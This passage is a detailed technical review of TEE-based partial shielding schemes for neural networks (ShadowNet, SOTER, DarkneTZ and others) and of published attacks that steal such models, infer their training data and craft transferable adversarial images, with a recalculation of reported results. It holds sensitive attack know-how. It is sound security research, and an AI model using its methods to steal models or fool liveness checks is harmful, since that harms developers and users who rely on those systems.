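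Giving every filter its own mask would double the number of filters the GPU has to run, so ShadowNet avoids most of that extra work by reusing masks. For a layer with 64 filters, it draws 12 masks and randomly assigns one to each filter, so each mask covers more than five filters on average. It then shuffles the 64 disguised filters together with the 12 masks, and the GPU runs all 76, about 20% more than before. Depthwise convolutions, a lighter type of layer that applies one filter to each input channel, get only the multipliers and the shuffling.

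ShadowNet also hides the data that flows between layers. The TEE adds fresh random numbers to each layer's input before releasing it, and subtracts their effect from the output. Otherwise, an attacker could solve for a layer's weights from its input and output, as they can for a hidden last layer that returns its scores.

On the test board, this protection made predictions take 61% longer for AlexNet and 221% longer for ResNet-44. For MobileNets, a family of networks designed for phones, the TEE needed 37 megabytes of data, mostly for hiding the layers' inputs, while the original model took up 17 megabytes. Using the GPU made the protected versions of three of the four test networks 9% to 13% faster than using the processor alone, and made the fourth 12% slower.

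### The conjecture and the experiment behind it

Sun and colleagues offer a proof, a conjecture and an experiment. According to the proof, the attacker has no reason to prefer one set of filters over another if both could have produced the weights he sees, given some choice of masks, multipliers and order. But this is true only if he found them equally plausible beforehand. Trained weights don't look like random numbers, and an attacker who owns a similar network has a very good idea of what they look like.

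Sun and colleagues conjecture that if an attacker needs *q* queries to steal a model that he can only query, he needs on the order of *q* to steal one protected by ShadowNet. They write this as O(*q*), which strictly sets only an upper limit. That limit is trivially true, because the attacker can always ignore the exposed weights. Their explanation makes clear that they believe he can't do significantly better than an attacker without access to any weights.

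ShadowNet supports this by counting the numbers an attacker would have to learn. He can build an equivalent network by copying the 76 exposed filters and adding a small layer that recombines their 76 outputs into the original 64. The paper's example is the first convolutional layer of a network. The original layer has 1,984 numbers to train, of which 1,728 are weights (3 × 3 × 3 × 64) and 256 are for batch normalisation, a step that rescales the outputs. The attacker's version has 5,120 (76 × 64 + 256). The paper concludes that he gains nothing by reusing the exposed filters.

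The conclusion depends on the choice of layer. The first layer takes a colour image, which has only three channels, so its filters are unusually small. A deeper layer of the same shape that takes 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 + 256 = 37,120 numbers to train. The attacker's version still has 5,120, so the exposed filters cut the numbers he must train to about a seventh.

Sun and colleagues used a network with four convolutional layers and the CIFAR-10 images. To build the attacker's network, they copied the disguised filters into the equivalent network, froze them and trained everything else with a learning rate of 0.01. For comparison, they also trained the victim and a third network with the attacker's structure but frozen random filters instead of the copied ones. After the same amount of training, the attacker's network was much less accurate than the victim. It also did worse than the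 network with random filters, which they took as evidence that the disguised weights contain no useful information about the originals.

The equivalent network could have matched the victim exactly. For each original filter, the recombining layer needs one number for the disguised filter, one for its mask and zeros for the other 74. Ordinary training from a random start did not find those numbers. The shared masks may also explain why the disguised filters did poorly compared with random ones. Filters that share a large mask look much alike, so 76 disguised filters may give the next layer little more variety than 12 random ones.

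Sun and colleagues also plotted accuracy against training time, whereas the conjecture is about the number of queries. They had no full-shielding baseline, since an attacker without access to the weights would train his whole network and have no reason to freeze random filters in it.

### What a public model adds

Neither test gave the attacker a public model close to the victim. Shen and colleagues initialized the unknown weights randomly. They report using "the open-source release of each model". If that release included trained weights, an attacker could have downloaded the victim itself, and the test could hardly measure theft. Sun and colleagues tested a small network of their own, which probably had no similar public model.

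Both teams knew that a network's early layers change little when a developer retrains it for a new task. Shen and colleagues describe this effect as the reasoning behind Schlögl and Böhme's eNNclave, and Sun and colleagues cite research on it when they suggest applying ShadowNet only to the most sensitive layers. But if the early layers change little, an attacker can also use a public model to estimate a fine-tuned victim's early weights, and use those estimates to work out disguised weights.

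Zhang and colleagues tested ShadowNet against an attacker who has the public model from which the developer started. The attacker must deal with the masks and the shuffled order. The masks fail because ShadowNet reuses them and exposes them along with the filters. When two exposed filters contain the same mask, subtracting one filter from the other cancels it. The attacker can tell that the mask is gone because the result has the narrow spread of trained weights, while the masks' random numbers are spread far more widely.

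The attacker still has to recover the order of the filters, and can do so with the public model. Fine-tuning changes each filter only a little, so a filter usually stays closer to the one it started from than to any other filter in that layer of the public model. Zhang and colleagues matched filters by distance and recovered more than 95% of their positions. In a layer of 64 filters, random guessing would place about one correctly. The matching needs no data or queries, though Zhang and colleagues then trained the recovered network on the victim's labels.

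According to the detailed account in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper, the attacker can recover the values of all the filters, and the 95% is the share of filters that the attacker then puts back in the right position. The body of the paper instead describes it as the share of the "obfuscated weights" that the attacker can recover, and Li and colleagues repeat this description in the later TEESlice paper. Zhang and colleagues don't break the figure down by network or layer.

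Zhang and colleagues also attacked a simpler disguise than the one in the preprint. Their description of ShadowNet includes the masks and the shuffling but omits the secret multiplier λᵢ on each filter. With the multipliers, removing a mask would leave a filter of the wrong length, so plain distance would be a less reliable guide to its origin. The filter would still point in the right direction, as (10, −15, 30) does, so comparing directions should work about as well. However, the 95% does not measure that case.

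The recovered filters were good enough to steal the models. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of five schemes, copies of ShadowNet-protected models were on average as accurate as copies of unprotected models, and copies of SOTER-protected models were nearly as accurate.

Later designers have treated resemblance to public models as a separate threat. The 2024 defence *GroupCover* identifies a weakness in how earlier schemes use randomness and describes it as common to existing TEE-based disguises. *MirageNet* (2026) breaks each convolutional layer into pieces, adds decoys and rescales the pieces to keep them from correlating with the filters of any public model.

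## The 2024 re-test of five schemes by an attacker with public weights

Zhang and colleagues released their paper in 2023 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They attacked ShadowNet and four other schemes with one method, on the same networks and data. In most cases, the attacker's copy was nearly as accurate as a copy of an unshielded model and several times as accurate as a copy of a fully shielded model.

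### Five ways to split a network

Zhang and colleagues searched the security, systems and machine-learning literature from 2018 to 2023 and found 15 designs that divide a network between a TEE and a GPU. They excluded Slalom, DarKnight and GINN because these cannot prevent model theft, a fourth because it needs two TEEs that check each other, and eNNclave because it lost too much accuracy in their measurements. They sorted the remaining ten into five groups by what the TEE holds and tested one scheme from each group with the settings its own paper recommends. The last column below comes from the survey that Li and colleagues added in the later journal version.

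| Group | Scheme tested | Inside the TEE | What its designers wanted to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep layers, near the output | DarkneTZ | The last layer | The model |
| Shallow layers, near the input | Serdab | The first four layers | The user's input |
| Large weights | Magnitude | The 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, and the ReLU layers | The model |
| Intermediate layers | SOTER | A random 20% of layers, plus the secret multipliers for the rest | The model and the correctness of its output |
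| Non-linear layers, with obfuscation | ShadowNet | The ReLU layers, plus the secrets that disguise the convolutional layers | The model |

Magnitude, a scheme Hou and colleagues published in 2022, hides the largest 1% of a network's weights and leaves the rest readable. It relies on the observation that a network's accuracy collapses if someone adds noise to a small number of its weights, from which its designers concluded that the largest weights matter most.

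Serdab, which Elgamal and Nahrstedt published in 2020, was designed to protect private images that a customer sends to an untrusted cloud server. It runs the first layers in the TEE because after a few layers the activations no longer look like the image. It doesn't try to keep the model secret, so its failure against model theft shows that hiding the early layers doesn't protect the weights, but not that Serdab fails at its own goal.

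*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) criticizes an earlier taxonomy, evidently this grouping, for sorting schemes by which layers they shield and ignoring the algebra used to disguise the exposed ones. SOTER illustrates the problem because it shields some layers and disguises the others. *Amulet* (2025) instead separates schemes that protect every layer in some way from schemes that protect only parts of the model, which puts ShadowNet with the designs that run everything in the TEE.

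### The attack in three phases

The researchers made each victim by fine-tuning a public model on one of four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, UTKFace, and STL10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. The main results cover AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16 on all four datasets, for twelve pairs of network and dataset. An appendix adds eight pairs using ResNet34 and VGG19, which are deeper versions of ResNet18 and VGG16.

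In the first phase, the attacker infers the victim's architecture from the exposed layers and the outputs, then prepares a substitute by downloading a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture and overwriting its weights with those he can read from the victim. Against DarkneTZ he copies every layer except the last, and against Serdab every layer except the first four. Against Magnitude he replaces individual weights, keeping the public values only for the 1% that are hidden. Against ShadowNet he removes the masks and restores the order of the filters before copying the weights.

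Zhang and colleagues describe the attack on SOTER as simply copying the exposed layers. They don't explain how the attacker deals with the secret multipliers, although their published code includes a separate program for SOTER. The attacker could estimate the multipliers from the lengths of the public model's weight vectors.

This phase is the only one that someone has to adapt by hand to each scheme. The rest runs automatically.

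In the second phase, the attacker has the victim label some images and trains the substitute on those labels, using the code from *Knockoff Nets*. The 1% limit on queries allows fewer than five labels per class for CIFAR-100 and fewer than 198 labels in total for UTKFace. The researchers describe the images only as data the attacker has collected, so it is unclear how closely they resemble the victim's own data.

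The third phase is membership inference, in which the attacker feeds his substitute's confidence scores to a classifier. The researchers took this step from ML-Doctor, a published toolkit for such attacks, and followed it in dividing each dataset into four parts. Two parts train and test the victim, and the attacker uses the other two to train his classifier. He therefore has a good deal of data from the same source as the victim's in this phase, but only a handful of labels in the second.

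The victim models in this phase had memorised their training data. The ResNet18 for CIFAR-100, for example, labelled 99.99% of its training images correctly but only 61.69% of new ones. Such a gap makes membership inference easy, which is useful here because a shield's protection can be measured only if the model has something to leak.

### One case in full: ResNet18 on CIFAR-100

These are the results for a ResNet18 that sorts CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes, from the least to the most accurate copy.

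| Scheme | Substitute accuracy | Relative to full shielding | Fidelity | Membership-inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shielding | 15.41% | 1.00 | 15.49% | 50.00% |
| DarkneTZ | 70.11% | 4.55 | 75.72% | 81.10% |
| Magnitude | 74.84% | 4.86 | 81.29% | 67.55% |
| Serdab | 78.01% | 5.06 | 88.49% | 82.92% |
| ShadowNet | 78.51% | 5.09 | 92.42% | 83.73% |
| SOTER | 79.28% | 5.14 | 86.92% | 76.31% |
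| No shielding | 81.63% | 5.30 | 95.40% | 82.75% |

An attacker who faces a fully shielded victim builds a copy that correctly labels 1,541 of the 10,000 test images, while the copy built by an attacker who faces DarkneTZ gets 7,011 right. Both attackers start from the same public model with the same budget, and they differ only in that the second can read every layer but the last.

That last layer contains 51,300 numbers (512 weights and a bias for each of 100 classes), and the attacker has fewer than 500 labels to recover them. The attack still works because the exposed layers already place images of the same class close together. DarkneTZ gives the best protection against theft in this row, but the copy is still within 12 points of the unshielded one.

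The schemes rank differently on accuracy and fidelity. The copy of the SOTER victim is slightly more accurate than that of the ShadowNet victim, but it agrees with its victim less often (86.92% against 92.42%). This is probably because the ShadowNet attacker recovers nearly all of its victim's filters, while the SOTER attacker has to fill a fifth of the layers with public weights.

The ShadowNet copy also repeats many of its victim's mistakes. It agrees with the victim on 9,242 images but labels only 7,851 correctly, so both must have given the same wrong answer on at least 1,391 images. The victim makes about 2,000 mistakes, and a model that had only learned the same task would not reproduce so many of them.

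The results in the membership column differ sharply from those Mo and colleagues reported for DarkneTZ. In their test, hiding the last layer of a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100 cut the attack's precision from 88.3% to 50.6%. In the 2024 re-test, hiding the last layer cut membership-inference accuracy only from 82.75% to 81.10%. The networks and measures differ, but the main change is that the attacker now relearns the missing layer and reads the confidence scores from his own copy.

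The unshielded results are noisy here too. Without shielding, the copy should have the victim's accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues list as 79.94%, but the table has 81.63%. In four of the twelve main cases, the listed accuracies of victim and copy differ by more than the fidelity permits, so the two sets of figures probably come from different training runs. The discrepancies are all below four points, which is small compared with the 66-point gap between full shielding and none.

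### Averages over twelve cases

The published ratios below are averages over the twelve cases, and a perfect shield would have a ratio of 1.00. The percentages are plain averages of the same twelve results.

| Scheme | Average substitute accuracy | Published ratio to full shielding | Average membership-inference accuracy | Published ratio to full shielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shielding | 24.3% | 1.00 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
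| SOTER | 73.1% | 3.76 | 58.0% | 1.16 |
| Magnitude | 76.0% | 3.91 | 62.3% | 1.25 |
| DarkneTZ | 78.3% | 3.92 | 63.9% | 1.28 |
| Serdab | 78.8% | 4.03 | 67.0% | 1.34 |
| ShadowNet | 78.2% | 4.28 | 69.8% | 1.39 |
| No shielding | 84.2% | 4.28 | 69.6% | 1.39 |

SOTER did best on both measures, but the attacker's copies of models it protected were still about four-fifths of the way from full shielding to complete theft. None of the schemes came close to the security of a fully shielded model, which was the goal of partial shielding.

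The published ratio for ShadowNet looks wrong. Dividing and averaging the twelve printed results reproduces the published figures for the other four schemes, but gives 3.98 for ShadowNet instead of 4.28. The recalculated ratio puts ShadowNet level with DarkneTZ and Serdab, and means copies of ShadowNet models were on average about six points less accurate than copies of unshielded ones. The correction does not change the verdict on the scheme.

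The paper's text also differs slightly from its table. It gives the unshielded ratio as 4.24 in the introduction and 4.26 in the results. It gives the range for the five schemes as 3.76 to 3.92, which leaves out Serdab and ShadowNet.

Fidelity followed the same pattern as accuracy. In one case where the attacker did well, VGG16 on STL10, the copies agreed with the victim on 86.81% to 97.29% of images under the five schemes, compared with 19.31% under full shielding. Adversarial examples made on the copies nearly always fooled the victims too.

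### Where the attacker did badly

The averages hide some cases in which a scheme seemed to work. SOTER's clearest success was AlexNet on STL10, where the attacker's copy reached 37.60% accuracy, compared with 15.26% under full shielding and 76.55% with no shield. ShadowNet did about as well there, at 35.98%. On UTKFace with the same network, SOTER held the copy to 58.86%, only ten points above full shielding.

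The protection did not carry over to other networks. On STL10, the copy of the SOTER victim reached 80.83% with ResNet18 and 89.46% with VGG16, the latter half a point below the unshielded copy. AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, so hiding a random 20% of them covers one or two, and the result may depend heavily on which.

The strangest results are in the appendix. Under Magnitude, the copy of a ResNet34 reached only 14.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.92% for the copy of a ResNet18. Full shielding held the ResNet34 copy to 12.07%. On UTKFace, the ResNet34 copy reached 45.87% under Magnitude, slightly below the 46.16% under full shielding. Under Serdab, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 similarly fell from 93.94% with ResNet18 to 30.88% with ResNet34.

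In these cases the attacker held 99% of the victim's weights and ended up with a copy that performed close to guessing. The attacker's training probably failed, because a somewhat deeper network is unlikely to make the largest 1% of weights so much more valuable. A network that mixes weights from two sources can start in a state from which ordinary training doesn't recover, and a real attacker who saw 14% accuracy would change the settings and try again. Zhang and colleagues give one figure for each case, with no spread over repeated runs, so we can't tell from the table whether the shield was strong or the training failed.

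The same doubt applies to SOTER's good results on membership inference. It had the lowest attack score of the five schemes in seven of the twelve cases, and for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 the attack was about as accurate as random guessing, at 50.10%. The attacker's copy of the model in that case had 66.06% accuracy, so the attacker had stolen a good part of the model but apparently learned nothing about its training data.

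Another of the paper's measures contradicts this. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on the victim's training images and its accuracy on new ones. For this copy it was 41.21 points, more than the 29.1 points of the unshielded model. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the simple rule of guessing "in" for every correctly labelled image has an accuracy of

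50% + (generalisation gap) / 2 = 50% + 20.6% = 70.6%

The chosen attack therefore missed a leak that was there. That attack relies on the copy's confidence, and this copy happened to be almost equally confident about both kinds of image, with a difference of 5.79 points against 36.08 for the unshielded model. Over the twelve cases, the generalisation gap averaged 23.8 points for SOTER, between 22 and 24 for the other four schemes, and 22.4 with no shielding. By that measure, none of the five reduced the leak.

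### Training before partition

Zhang and colleagues trace all five failures to what they call training before partition, in which a developer trains a public model on private data and only then decides which part to hide. Each training step adjusts every weight a little, so both the hidden and exposed parts contain private information wherever the developer divides the network.

The attacker starts with public weights in every layer under full shielding, and with the victim's weights in every layer but the last against DarkneTZ. If fine-tuning had changed only the last layer, these starting weights would be the same and the attacks would give the same results. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the resulting copies differ by almost 55 points. That difference comes from how fine-tuning on the private data changed the exposed layers, at least if the attacker under full shielding made reasonable use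 of his few labels.

The five schemes hide the end of the network, the beginning, the largest weights, a random selection, and the order of the filters, each for a different reason. Yet the average accuracy of the attacker's copies is similar across the five, ranging from 73.1% to 78.8%.

It is uncertain how much the public weights add to the attack. Measuring this would require comparing two otherwise identical attackers, one who fills the gaps with public weights and one who fills them with random numbers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the second. Earlier tests used random numbers, but on different networks and data, so comparing results across papers can't isolate the effect of the public weights.

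The public model probably helps an attacker very little against DarkneTZ. The usual public versions of these networks sort images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their last layer doesn't fit a victim with ten or 100 classes, so the attacker still has to learn that layer from scratch.

The public weights matter more for SOTER, Serdab and Magnitude, because these schemes hide parts of the network that the attacker can't easily learn from labels alone. For ShadowNet, the attacker needs the public weights to put the filters back in order.

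Every victim in the re-test descended from a public model that the attacker could find, which also limits how far the results apply. The re-test doesn't include a developer who trains a network from scratch on its own architecture, which would leave the attacker no such starting point. Such developers are becoming rare, however. *TensorShield* (2025), a later defence, assumes that the provider trains its private model from a large public one, and names model stealing and membership inference as the threats to defend against. *Amulet* likewise accepts that the exposed part of a split model keeps some of what the original learned.

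If the problem is training the model before choosing which part to expose, the remedy is to choose first. The developer would then leave the exposed part exactly as it is in the public model and train only the part that stays in the TEE. Schlögl and Böhme's eNNclave had already worked this way, but it lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues built their own defence, TEESlice, on the same principle.

### A standard for later tests

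The re-test also set a pattern for judging a scheme. The researchers run the same attack against the scheme and both baselines. They let the attacker download whatever the developer could, and adapt the start of the attack to the scheme. They repeat this over many networks and datasets, since a scheme that looks strong on one network and dataset can fail on another, as SOTER did.

Zhang and colleagues use seven measures. Three concern theft: substitute accuracy, fidelity and transfer rate. Four concern the training data: the accuracy of membership attacks based on confidence scores and on gradients, the generalisation gap, and the confidence gap. The main paper reports only substitute accuracy and the accuracy of the confidence-based attack. The other measures are in the preprint's appendix, but for the conference version they were moved to a website. That is a pity, because the generalisation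 gap is informative about SOTER.

For the pass mark they write a condition. If *R*(*C*) is the attacker's success against a split *C*, and *R*(full) his success against full shielding, the split is secure when

| *R*(*C*) − *R*(full) | < Δ

where Δ is the largest difference the developer will tolerate. They don't recommend a value for Δ. In practice they call a scheme more effective the closer its ratio comes to 1.00, and none of the five came close enough for the choice to matter.

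In their published summary, the conference's reviewers called the evaluation comprehensive and rigorous. The reservations they recorded were about the encryption in TEESlice.

Li and colleagues' 2024 journal version expands the survey and the main tables but leaves the original twelve results unchanged. It lists 18 designs, sorted by whether they cut the network at one point or several. Eight of the designs are meant to protect the model, but only five of those had been tested with attempts to steal it. The list includes newer designs such as NNSplitter, which also hides selected weights. The researchers didn't attack NNSplitter because protecting a model with it takes too much training.

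The main tables now include the preprint appendix's results for ResNet34 and VGG19, for twenty cases in all. The ratio for unshielded models rises to 4.57, and the five schemes range from 3.85 to 4.56. ShadowNet's 4.56 repeats the earlier error, as its twenty printed results average 4.39. The membership inference ratios hardly change, at 1.16 to 1.36 for the five schemes and 1.37 with no shield.

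With eight more cases, SOTER fell from first to third of the five schemes against theft, with a ratio of 4.20, and Magnitude became the best at 3.85. Magnitude ranks first largely because of the two ResNet34 cases in which the attacker's copy ended up near the level of full shielding. Those two results are suspicious, so the ranking gives a developer little basis for choosing among these schemes.

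Li and colleagues also added a discussion of possible flaws in their tests. They defend their choice of attacks by saying that reusing established implementations makes the results easier to compare and repeat. But standard attacks aren't tuned to each defence, which seems to explain the failures on ResNet34 and the missed leak under SOTER. Li and colleagues extended TEESlice to transformers, the architecture behind language models, but tested the five older schemes only on image classifiers.

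## Adversarial examples that transfer from the copy to the original

Some attackers want a copy of a network so that they can fool the original. The apps that Zhang and colleagues surveyed include identity-card readers and liveness checks, which decide whether the face in front of a camera is real. To get past such a check, an attacker needs an image that the app will misclassify, and a copy lets him design one in private. The copy doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as it responds to small changes in an image much as the original does.

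### How the attacker makes the images

Zhang and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard method. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, while PGD changes the pixels to increase it. The attacker starts from an ordinary image and repeats

*x*′ ← clip( *x*′ + α · sign(∂(loss)/∂*x*′) )

The loss is the substitute's loss on the altered image *x*′. The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel value, and α is the step size. The clip operation pulls back any value that has moved more than 0.03 from the original. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 8 of 255 brightness levels, which most people would not notice. After seven steps, the attacker inputs the image to the victim model.

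In the re-test, the attacker uses all his queries to build the copy and doesn't query the victim while making the adversarial images. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of how adversarial examples transfer between models, also rules out querying the victim at that stage.

A simplified case shows why a rough copy can be enough. Suppose a network's score for the right class is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every value by 0.03 in the harmful direction lowers the score by

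3,072 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 9.2

Moving the values in random directions typically changes the score by only 0.17, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker whose copy gives the right direction for 60% of the values and the wrong one for 40% gets 20% of the full effect, or 1.8, about 11 times the effect of random noise. Over such small changes, real networks often behave roughly like weighted sums.

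### Transfer rates in the re-test

The rates below come from the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper and cover all twenty combinations of five networks and four datasets. The averages are unweighted means of the printed rates.

| Scheme | Lowest | Highest | Average | Cases at exactly 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shielding | 4.15% | 27.46% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Magnitude | 6.27% | 100% | 88.3% | 9 |
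| SOTER | 58.45% | 100% | 97.3% | 13 |
| ShadowNet | 64.08% | 100% | 98.2% | 18 |
| DarkneTZ | 95.15% | 100% | 99.7% | 16 |
| No shielding | 98.77% | 100% | 99.9% | 18 |

Serdab is omitted because all twenty of its values in the transfer table are identical to its values in the fidelity table. The journal version by Li and colleagues plots transfer rates as curves and does not give the missing numbers.

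The researchers appear to have used 343 images for AlexNet on UTKFace, because every printed rate except Serdab's is a whole number of images out of 343. SOTER's 92.71% is 318 images, for example, and the 9.33% under full shielding is 32. For ResNet18 on the same dataset, the total appears to be 335. These totals fit a test that started with 384 images and kept those the victim labelled correctly, since the victims' accuracies are 89.42% and 86.97% respectively. If so, the victim's ordinary mistakes did not count as successes for the attacker. With so few images, small differences in the table are negligible. DarkneTZ's 99.10% for ResNet18 on UTKFace is three images short of 100%.

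The case of SOTER with AlexNet on UTKFace shows why a developer should not rely on accuracy alone.

| Measure | Full shielding | SOTER | No shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute accuracy | 48.62% | 58.86% | 90.01% |
| Fidelity | 49.36% | 60.17% | 99.82% |
| Transfer rate | 9.33% | 92.71% | 100.00% |

SOTER did well here on accuracy, since the attacker got only a quarter of the way from full shielding to complete theft, and it did about as well on fidelity. But the attacker could use this poor copy to fool the victim on more than nine images in ten, probably because most of the copy's layers came from the victim. One or two wrong layers are enough to spoil the copy's labels, but the gradient still passes back to the pixels through all the others.

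The same thing happened to a lesser degree with AlexNet on STL10, the case where SOTER and ShadowNet gave the best protection against theft. The copies labelled fewer than 40% of images correctly, but adversarial images made on them fooled the victim 58.45% of the time for SOTER and 64.08% for ShadowNet, compared with 13.12% under full shielding.

Partial shielding kept the transfer rate roughly as low as full shielding did in only two cases, both using the Magnitude scheme with ResNet34. The rates were 6.27% on CIFAR-10 and 8.90% on UTKFace. These are also the two cases where the attacker's training seems to have failed, so they are weak evidence that the scheme protects the model.

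### Why the rates cannot rank the schemes

Without those two cases, Magnitude averages 97.3%, so all four schemes average between 97% and 100%. From these averages, a developer can tell that every scheme leaks but not which one leaks least. DarkneTZ has the highest average of the four, yet it gave the best protection against theft for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

Part of the reason is that the victims were easy to fool. Zhang and colleagues trained them without hardening them against adversarial examples, and an attacker with full access succeeded almost every time. Hardened victims would probably show larger differences between the schemes, and the choice of substitute would also matter more. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared attacks made on defended and undefended substitutes. Against defended victims, some attacks were far more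 effective when made on a defended substitute, while others worked better when made on an undefended one. An attacker facing partial shielding can copy a hardened victim's exposed weights, so the substitute starts with much of the same hardening.

A test could also measure how much of the transfer comes from the exposed layers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses a suitable design on systems that combine an image encoder with a language model. It varies the encoder while keeping the language model and the component that connects them fixed, so any change in transfer must come from the encoder. For partial shielding, a tester could keep the exposed layers fixed and vary only the attacker's replacements for the hidden ones.

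### TEESlice and the choice of architecture

TEESlice, the defence that Zhang and colleagues built, had transfer rates from 1.49% to 26.73%, averaging 12.0%, slightly below full shielding. In some cases the rate was higher when the attacker built the copy with the original network's architecture instead of the one TEESlice uses. For VGG16 on STL10, it rose from 14.91% to 39.18%. The researchers attribute this to adversarial examples transferring more easily between networks of the same architecture.

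That explanation makes it unclear which network the researchers attacked. TEESlice ships a new network built on ResNet18 regardless of the original, so a copy with the VGG16 architecture should have no special advantage against it. The printed rates suggest that the researchers showed the images to the original network. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the TEESlice and DarkneTZ rates both correspond to whole numbers of images out of 325, although the network that TEESlice ships labels more images correctly than the original does (86.37% against 83.71%). The same pattern appears in several other cases. If the target was the original, these rates do not show how easily an attacker could fool the network that a developer using TEESlice would ship.

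### An attacker with activations but no weights

*Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025) tests an attacker who has none of the victim's weights. A device runs the first layers of a network and sends their activations to a cloud server, which runs the rest. The attacker intercepts these activations.

The researchers describe two situations in which this could happen. In one, the device's layers run in a TEE, and a side channel leaks the activations, or the key that encrypts them, but is too slow to leak the weights. In the other, the attacker is an ordinary customer of a service that shows its users the activations.

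The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker works out the shape of the activations, which arrive as one long list of numbers instead of a stack of grids. Neighbouring positions in a grid tend to rise and fall together, so the correlations between entries repeat at intervals equal to the grid's width. With 512 images, the researchers recovered the right width for every network and split point they tried.

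2. He splits an untrained VGG16 in two and inserts a small block of layers that converts its activations to the intercepted shape.

3. He trains this copy to match the victim both at the split and at the output, giving equal weight to the two errors. Depending on the run, he sees the victim's scores, only its labels, or no output at all, in which case he uses the images' true labels.

4. He runs PGD on the copy for 20 steps, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, or 0.031, almost the same as in the re-test.

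The victim models were VGG16, ResNet56 and MobileNetV2, all trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker trained copies of them on 5,000 of the dataset's test images, and the researchers kept the other 5,000 for the attacks.

In the PGD result that the researchers highlight, using the activations raised the transfer rate from 61% to 96%. The gain was largest against ResNet56, at up to 51%, which they attribute to the similarity between copy and victim. This explanation is puzzling, because the copy was a VGG16 and so was one of the other victims.

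They also tested attacks that continue to query the victim while making each image. One of these, GFCS, uses the copy to choose which changes to try, and makes up to 100 queries per image to find changes that fool the victim. The results below are for ResNet56, with copies that the attacker trained on the victim's labels alone. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

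| Largest change allowed | Success without activations | Success with activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.7% | 43.5% |
| 0.5 | 38.0% | 72.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.3% | 93.5% |
| 1.5 | 77.2% | 95.7% |

These rates are all multiples of 1/92, so the test apparently used only 92 images, but the gaps are too large to be chance. The gap is widest at 0.5, at about 35 points, and shrinks to about 19 at 1.5 as the better copy nears 100%. On a 32 × 32 image, a limit of 0.03 per value allows a total change of up to 0.03 × √3,072 = 1.66, more than any row in this table. A tighter limit might have separated the schemes in the re-test.

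Testers can also avoid the ceiling by measuring how large a change the attacker needs. In GFCS attacks on ResNet56 with 25 queries per image and no limit on the size of the change, the average successful change fell from 0.77 to 0.42 when the copy had learned from activations as well as labels. The success rate rose from 86% to 99%.

Using intercepted activations can also weaken the attack. If the victim's split is deep in the network and the attacker matches the activations to a shallow layer of his copy, adversarial examples from that copy can transfer worse than those from a copy that ignores the activations. He doesn't know where the split is, but he can train several copies on the same intercepted data and keep the one that labels ordinary images best. In these experiments, that copy's adversarial examples also tended to transfer best. Accuracy is a useful guide here because all the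 copies are of one victim and built in the same way, whereas it was a poor guide to SOTER's protection because the SOTER copy contained the victim's own layers.

### Comparing the two attackers

The table below compares the device–cloud attacker with the re-test's attacker on DarkneTZ, using the CIFAR-10 results.

| | Attacker on DarkneTZ | Device–cloud attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's weights | All but the last layer | None |
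| Starting point | Public model | Untrained VGG16 |
| Images for training the copy | Fewer than 500 | 5,000 |
| PGD steps | 7 | 20 |
| Transfer rate without the leak | 9–17% | 61% |
| Transfer rate with the leak | 99–100% | 96% |

Leaked weights help an attacker more than leaked activations, since an attacker with weights reached a slightly higher transfer rate with a tenth of the images. The rates differ much more without either leak. The device–cloud attacker fooled the victim 61% of the time, while the re-test's attacker fooled a fully shielded victim only 9–17% of the time. The victims also differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the device–cloud attacker's larger training set and longer attack. The low transfer rates under full shielding therefore depend partly on the re-test's small query budget.

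An attacker on a partly shielded network could also combine the two methods. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees the inputs and outputs of a hidden group of layers can train replacement layers on them. Serdab, for example, hides the first four layers but passes their activations to the GPU undisguised, so each image gives the attacker thousands of numbers to match instead of a single label. The attacker in the re-test used only the labels, so the results may understate what Serdab leaks.

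### Fooling a hidden model without a copy

An attacker can also work on the victim directly, by repeatedly changing an image and watching the labels. *TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to run a whole vision transformer, a type of image network, inside TrustZone. For one such network, DeiT-Base, it reports attack success rates of 99.40% with the model exposed and 60.00% with it hidden. The attack on the hidden model uses only labels and does not need a stolen copy. The paper gives neither the number of queries nor the size of the changes, so the two rates may not be directly comparable. Still, 60% against a fully hidden model is far above the 4–27% that the re-test measured by transfer.

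## How much of a network must be shielded before the attacker gains nothing

If hiding one layer is not enough, a developer can hide more. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the share of the network that each scheme shielded, repeating the attacks at each step to find the point where the attacker did no better than against a fully shielded model.

### How the search works

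The search runs through the settings *C* of a scheme, such as hiding the last three layers, and picks the cheapest one that meets the pass mark from the re-test, where *R* is the attacker's success and Δ the tolerance:

*C*\* = the *C* with the lowest cost(*C*) among those where | *R*(*C*) − *R*(full) | < Δ

The cost is the share of the network's multiplications and additions that the TEE performs. For a convolutional layer, the count is

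2 × *c*in × *k*² × *h* × *w* × *c*out

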